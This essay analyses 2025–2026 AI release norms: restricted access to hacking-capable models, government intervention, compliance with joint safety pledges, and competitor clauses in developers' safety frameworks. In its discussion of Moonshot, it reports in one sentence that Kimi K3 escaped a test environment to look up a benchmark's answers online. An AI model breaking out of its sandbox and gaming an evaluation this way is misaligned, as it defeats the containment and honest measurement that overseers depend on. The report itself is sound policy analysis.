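Comparing a release with other open models also has a weakness. If a developer asks how much danger its model would add to what people can already download, the added danger shrinks each time somebody else publishes a stronger model. Every developer could apply the test honestly and the total danger would still rise, because the least cautious developer keeps raising the baseline. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American developer Thinking Machines, takes a stricter position. The company treats a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities as important but not sufficient,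 and says it will widen access in stages, only as far as the evidence supports.

### Why one release is enough

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse its decision, because strangers already have copies, whereas a firm that cheats on a price agreement can raise its price again after its rivals retaliate. The developer also can't watch what people do with the model or make them install a safety update. As with synthetic DNA, a criminal needs only one source, so a norm of withholding weights works only if every developer that could build the model follows it.

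Suppose each such developer has a 5% chance of publishing the model in any year, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that nobody publishes it within a year is 0.95³, or 86%. With ten, it is 60% over one year and 36% over two. In reality the chance falls faster, because more developers become able to build a given model as time passes. Developers also disagree about the danger, so the least worried one will tend to decide for everybody. As the LLaMA leak showed, even one person with access to the files can make that decision.

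Retaliation doesn't help much. The other developers could threaten to publish their own weights, but that would add to the danger the norm was meant to prevent, and a company that believes in open models might welcome it. Gan's finding that publishing everything at once could slow a race doesn't address this danger, because it concerns developers' incentives to hurry, not what criminals could do with the models.

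Withholding a model can still give defenders time to fix their systems. A model's size also offers some protection. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, although a criminal group could rent the machines to run it.

### Mythos and the vetted users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The main argument for withholding it was that doing so could gain time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Google, one of its main rivals, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

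Anthropic gave up sales to the general public but would still earn some revenue from the model. After $100 million of free credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they fed in and $125 per million the model produced. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source developers objected to the decision on safety grounds, because they thought every defender should have the model, not only those Anthropic had picked. The restriction also let one company decide who could use one of the most powerful hacking tools yet built.

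A week later, OpenAI offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that refuses fewer requests about hacking. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) likened the new restrictions to those on GPT-2. OpenAI's plans predated Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, although the timing could suggest copying. OpenAI had promised tiered access for defenders in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published the previous December, when its models' scores on hacking contests had just risen from 27% to 76% in three months. It opened the programme in February, two months before the Mythos announcement.

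The two companies also restricted different things. Anthropic withheld an entire model because of what it could do. OpenAI kept selling its general models to everyone, with safeguards that block most hacking requests, and reserved only the more permissive versions for people whose identity it had checked. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and said it aimed to give thousands of individuals access. In May, two weeks after putting GPT-5.5 on general sale, it introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described as mainly more permissive, not much more capable.

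Google joined them in July by limiting Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model specialised in finding and repairing flaws, to governments and trusted partners. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) said this would give defenders a head start while reducing misuse. By September Google had a successor model and more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Google kept selling its general models, so its policy was closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's.

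| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it restricted | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Models with fewer refusals on security work | Verified individuals and a few organisations |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, the whole model | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
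| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, the whole model | About 20 companies at first |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | More than 650 partners |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Looser safeguards on its main models | Security professionals, in three tiers |

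Anthropic also moved towards its rivals' approach. On 2 June, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos, and that it was working on such safeguards as fast as it could. By 12 June, Fable 5, another powerful Anthropic model, was on general sale with new safeguards. By October, Anthropic's verification scheme looked much like OpenAI's, with one set of rules for the public and looser ones for approved specialists. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had restricted the strongest hacking tools of its new model, Astra, in September after the model found and combined two unknown flaws in tests.

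All three core developers now restrict their most permissive hacking tools to people they have vetted. This practice has lasted through several generations of models, which makes it the most successful release norm so far, if it is a norm. It costs the companies fairly little, because they can sell the same underlying model to everybody else and the vetted users are paying customers. Withholding a whole model costs much more. OpenAI was the only rival to do that in the months after Mythos, and it did so because the government asked.

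### Washington's part

On 12 June the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without any bypass. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The models returned on 1 July.

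Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The Information noted the likeness to Mythos, but the reason Altman gave his staff was that the federal government had asked for the limit and would approve access "customer by customer". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. An executive order signed that month had also set up only a voluntary system, under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release.

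A request is hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's product off the market. However, OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In a memo reported in the same article, Altman called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release in early July, after the Commerce Department had tested it and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

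The best clue to OpenAI's motives is what it did when the pressure eased. It had always wanted a broad release of GPT-5.6 and sought one within weeks, so the limit on the whole model came mostly from the government. It had restricted its permissive hacking models before the June order and continued to do so afterwards, so that practice seems to have been its own choice. Google's motives are harder to infer. By July it had first-hand experience of Mythos as a partner, and had seen both rivals restrict access and the government shut down a competitor's models. Any of these could explain its caution, as could a judgement that its new model was dangerous.

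Government pressure may also have weakened the incentive to copy good practice. Anthropic says testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch, but the government shut the model down anyway. A rival watching this would have learned to consult Washington early, but not necessarily to test as thoroughly.

### Open weights after Mythos

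None of these limits binds developers outside the leading few. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed the leading ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Lawfare concluded from a call to action by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it was already too late to keep such abilities from malicious users.

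Closed models may be helping the fringe catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Any public release makes this possible. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, a leader that limits access to a model slows developers who would imitate it as well as people who would misuse it.

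Many companies oppose any norm against publishing weights. On 24 July 2026, 235 of them signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft organised. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the signers included Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signers argued that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that a few closed providers become single points of failure. They said open models let many researchers find weaknesses and build safeguards, and they defended distillation as a normal technique. Some signers had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to people who run open models.

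Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest because it sells only closed models, did not sign. Three days later it published its own position. In it, Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, called for action against large-scale distillation, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. OpenAI and Google publish some smaller models and keep their best ones closed. The leaders therefore share a habit of withholding their strongest weights, but this isn't a norm because they don't agree that others should do the same.

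The clearest restraint over open weights in 2026 came from Moonshot, a company on the fringe of the frontier developers. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The company did not want a publicly downloadable model to extend what AI can do in hacking, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over*.

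Moonshot noticed that its model's hacking skill was growing as it trained the model on more tasks, so it removed security material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). To measure the effect, it asked the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with normal defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control. A version trained on the full data succeeded in 90.5% of tasks, compared with 81% for the version Moonshot released.

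The cut doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but anyone can download the model, and it still succeeds 81% of the time. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cut took Moonshot's model from above DeepSeek's to below it. By that measure, the release added little to what attackers could already download. But this again compares a release with what others have published, a standard that will permit more next year than it does now.

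Moonshot also gave up little performance to make this cut. The finished model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. The cut may not be permanent, because a user with the weights can train the model on the missing material. Moonshot compared two versions of its model, whereas OpenAI had tested in 2025 how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss. OpenAI's kind of test is more informative for a model that nobody can withdraw after release.

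Like OpenAI in June, Moonshot was acting under political pressure. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A week before the new model appeared, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot must have changed its training data before then, though it may have known the proposal was coming. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company published the weights on schedule in early November. After one month, it is too early to tell whether DeepSeek or Zhipu will make similar cuts. Meanwhile, an attacker who wants the skills K3.1 Pro lacks can use DeepSeek's model.

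## Have developers kept the safety pledges they signed together?

OpenAI and Google had not promised each other anything when they limited who could use their hacking tools. But developers have signed joint safety pledges three times since 2023, each time at a government's invitation. A shared text should help a norm form, because each signer knows what the others have said they will do. None of the three pledges set a penalty for breaking it.

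| Pledge | Companies | What they promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15, then Apple in 2024 | Testing, security, public reports and five other things | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16, then four more | A published safety framework with limits on risk | A summit in France in early 2025 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Six | Internal controls, risk reviews, outside audits and board review | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |

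### Scoring the White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on their models, study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The promises would last until regulation covered the same issues.

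*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording the companies signed. One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team publicly and publish something to suggest that the team had enough resources or authority. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so press reports and leaks did not affect the scores.

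The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. The two-month head start explains little of that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Scores differed more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, than by signing date. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average.

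This doesn't mean the Forum made its members behave better. They are among the largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most people watching them. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it doesn't show how much the companies changed because of what they signed.

The companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated because companies without models that generate sound or images got the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, and the difference is whether Palantir gets no marks or full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

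### Silence and breach

A score of zero for protecting model weights doesn't prove that a company left them unprotected. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. A company could in principle have kept most of its other promises and received no credit for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they sometimes gave companies the benefit of the doubt. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

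The study's averages alone can't show whether companies keep promises better when outsiders can check them. Because the method counts only public evidence, it gives low scores to promises outsiders can't check, whether or not companies keep them. Comparing promises that are equally easy to check is more informative.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it | Can outsiders check? |
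|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 of 16 | Yes |
| Report the safety tests | 5 of 16 | Yes |
| Share non-public information with a government | 2 of 16 | Rarely |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 or 2 of 16 | Rarely |

Companies can leave a promise unkept even when it is easy to check, if keeping it does little for sales. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, yet all 16 companies described their models' abilities and only five described their safety tests. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, whereas safety results may put customers off. Similarly, half the companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people who report flaws. They can't easily blame secrecy for that score, because a reward only works if people know about it.

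Frontier developers have a better record than the signatories as a whole. At the end of 2024, the five companies reporting safety tests were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These included every signatory of the 2023 commitments that is usually counted as a frontier developer. xAI is usually counted as one too, but it never signed.

The objection about silence is a strong defence against an accusation of bad faith, but a weaker defence of the pledge as a norm among rivals. A developer that will spend heavily on guarding its weights only if its competitors do the same gets no reassurance from precautions it never hears about. Wang and colleagues propose that signers publish a progress report, for example six months after making a pledge. They point to a page where Anthropic lists what it has done about each of its commitments, though this is Anthropic's own assessment. Companies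 can be generous in assessing themselves. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already credited that material under a different promise.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signer agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to set out in its framework the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

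Twelve of the eventual 20 signers published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices. Ten of the 16 original signers had kept their promise to publish a framework.

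Some of those ten already had frameworks when the Seoul summit began. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed before the summit. The deadline probably had more influence on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published frameworks in the days around the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not finish its framework until August 2025.

The six signers that published nothing faced few consequences beyond appearing on lists like METR's, and because they stated no thresholds, no one can show that they crossed one. All six were outside the leading group, so the pledge worked best among the companies closest to the frontier. That is somewhat reassuring if the danger comes only from the most capable models, but less so for misuse, because Zhipu went on to publish GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can build working cyberattacks.

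Publication is also the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to verify. It is harder to check whether a company has kept its risks below the thresholds, because the company sets the thresholds and runs most of the tests itself. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the signers' policies, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The group did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their makers. Such grades depend on the grader's idea of a good policy, but they illustrate that a company can meet a publishing deadline with a weak document.

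An earlier promise to the British government was harder for outsiders to check. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anyone who looks can see that a safety framework is missing, but the public needed a journalist to learn about the missing access. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the American government's institute direct access to their models, so for those two at least, the earlier delay does not look like a firm refusal to be tested.

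### Late and missing safety reports

Frontier developers also customarily published a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with each important new model. The White House commitments put part of this custom in writing. In 2025, four companies departed from the custom within about four months.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later, followed by fuller documentation. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available, although the public could already use the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments. It also says that Meta released Llama 4, its main model that year, with no technical report.

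OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This was a reasonable reading of what OpenAI had signed, but not the only one. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 among the models that then defined it. The promise applied to GPT-4.1, which was better than GPT-4, if "current" meant July 2023, but not if the frontier moves as companies release stronger models. Nobody had the authority to decide between the two readings. The version that companies signed in September 2023 instead covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best.

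xAI could not make OpenAI's argument about Grok 4, which it released in July as the most capable model in the world. It published no safety report until late August, about six weeks afterwards. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not shared the results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul terms summarised by Freshfields require openness about a company's framework without mentioning a report on each model. It is therefore fairer to accuse xAI of breaking a custom than of breaking a written promise.

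The custom of publishing a report when a model is released does seem to have been a real norm. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without one, which suggests they thought xAI had an obligation to publish. However, they were speaking for themselves, and one of their employers had skipped a report three months earlier. Google and xAI eventually published their reports, so the visibility of the missing reports may have shortened the delays, but it did not prevent them. Many customers have already chosen a model by the time its report appears six weeks late.

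OpenAI published a safety report with its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025, which suggests that the lapses had not become standard practice. Later reports are harder to interpret because the European Union and California have since made some disclosure about frontier risks compulsory, so a company that publishes in 2026 may be doing so to obey the law rather than to keep to the norm.

### A transparency score that rose and fell

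The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly, scoring companies on 100 indicators that cover such things as the data and computing power used to build a model, how it was tested and its effects once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

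Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. Instead of relying on what companies had already published, the researchers asked them to submit reports, which led companies to reveal new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. This is encouraging, since asking took little effort and nobody could force the companies to answer. But six of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, including Anthropic and xAI, did not submit a report, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

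The fall in the average overstates how much companies regressed. The 2025 edition used revised indicators, so its scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. It also included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. Comparing the same companies across years removes the effect of the newcomers but not the effect of the new indicators.

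| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The three core developers' scores fell by about eight points on average, less than half the drop in the overall average. The revised indicators could easily account for a few points, but Meta's drop from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18 are too large to explain that way. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

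Few of these declines broke a joint pledge, because the index gives a lot of weight to matters the pledges barely mention, such as training data and energy use. A company can also do well on one measure and badly on another. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, yet it never produced the framework it promised in Seoul. OpenAI had the best score on the White House commitments, but in 2025 it ranked second to last among the six companies the index has followed since 2023.

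The three companies with the highest scores (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, which may push them to be more open by asking harder questions than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, publicity can bring the frontier developers up to roughly the same level but gives them little reason to go further.

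### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and here it refers to AI broadly (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges, did not sign.

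The accord sets up four layers of control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described them after the meeting, as reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026):

- Each company puts internal controls in place and finds ways to detect problems.
- It reviews its own risks.
- Outside auditors and evaluators examine it.
- Its board of directors independently reviews the auditors' reports.

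The accord's main advance on 2023 is its use of outside auditors, since no one was then responsible for checking whether the companies did what they said. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. Zuckerberg presented it as a start that the whole industry could accept.

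The government has kept up some pressure since then. In October the White House task force that oversees the accord began work and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so companies have reason to take the warning seriously even without a stated penalty. If they comply, it may be more because they fear the government than because of what they expect of one another.

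The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

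None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so compliance could not yet be judged. Under earlier pledges, companies near the frontier usually produced the documents they had promised by a certain date, so most of the roadmaps will probably appear on time or soon after. An auditor's appointment is easy to confirm if the company names the firm, but rivals will find it harder to tell whether an internal team has any power or whether the minimum standards are demanding.

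The audits have no completion date, so a company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor in December and go on releasing models for months before the audit is finished. Zuckerberg says the auditors' reports go to each company's board. Unless the companies also publish them, competitors will learn little more than that an audit took place.

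## Why do safety policies let a developer loosen its rules when rivals do?

Joint pledges leave most of the detail to each company's own safety framework. Several frameworks include a competitor clause, which makes a developer's obligations depend on what rivals do. The clause keeps a careful company from losing ground to careless ones, but it can also lead careful companies to lower their standards towards those of the least careful. Anthropic published the first safety framework and logs every revision, so the change from a firm promise to a conditional one is easiest to trace in its policy.

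### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted mainly of if-then promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. If Anthropic could not introduce them in time, it would pause development and deployment.

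From the start, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The company's example was a case where a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic said it would put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The wider exception was in a footnote. The announcement, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, instead stressed that Anthropic was "maintaining our commitment not to train or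 deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also loosened some requirements without mentioning rivals. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. At the same time, it admitted finishing its latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

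A developer can loosen its rules without a competitor clause. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that the company no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect.

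### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Its main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that making commitments alone made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

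Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because of what rivals might do later, which the old exception already covered.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely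 enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, but only by reducing what an honest declaration would require of Anthropic.

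Anthropic kept every safeguard already in use. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever rivals did, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thought it was right to proceed. It also published a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic had presented security strong enough to stop most theft by states as its own obligation, but it changed this to a recommendation for the whole industry.

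### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

Appendix A of the new policy covers three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | "A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
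| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" | Yes |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard" | "Not necessarily" |

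The table omits the most important case for a close race, in which Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in this case. A single careless competitor releases it from the second promise, even if every other developer has excellent safeguards.

The new policy also reverses the default when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if competitors fell short. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and requires stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. The two policies would work similarly if all developers could see each other's safeguards. But if Anthropic had two careful rivals and an even chance of confirming that each was careful, it would confirm both only a quarter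 of the time. In the other three quarters, the old policy would have kept Anthropic's safeguards high, while the new one would let it proceed with weaker ones. Anthropic says that in many cases it will not have enough information to know which situation applies.

A recent safeguard at OpenAI illustrates the third promise. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, using about 20% extra computing. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this was much better than its own monitoring, and could copy it with a similar amount of extra computing, it would have to make a serious effort to do so, but it could continue training in the meantime.

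Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without changing these three promises. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. No rival could hold Anthropic to this statement of intent. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

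However, the first two promises depend on the definition of "highly capable", which has changed. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also qualify if Anthropic observed or expected progress at double the earlier rate that was plausibly due to automated research and likely to accelerate further. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing overall progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic can therefore change when it must delay by changing a definition, though it has to publish the change.

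### How other developers worded their clauses

OpenAI added its competitor clause to the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and it drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

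| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What weakens the obligation | Any close rival without strong safeguards | A confirmed case of a rival with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards |
| Who decides | The company; its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report if the decision rests partly on rivals' risks | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
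| What it must disclose | Its reasoning, in a partly redacted Risk Report | The change itself, with information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
| What floor remains | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A level above the rival's |

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than critics of the clause might expect, but rivals can also influence its decisions through ordinary release reviews. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI might not treat the result as a change it had to announce.

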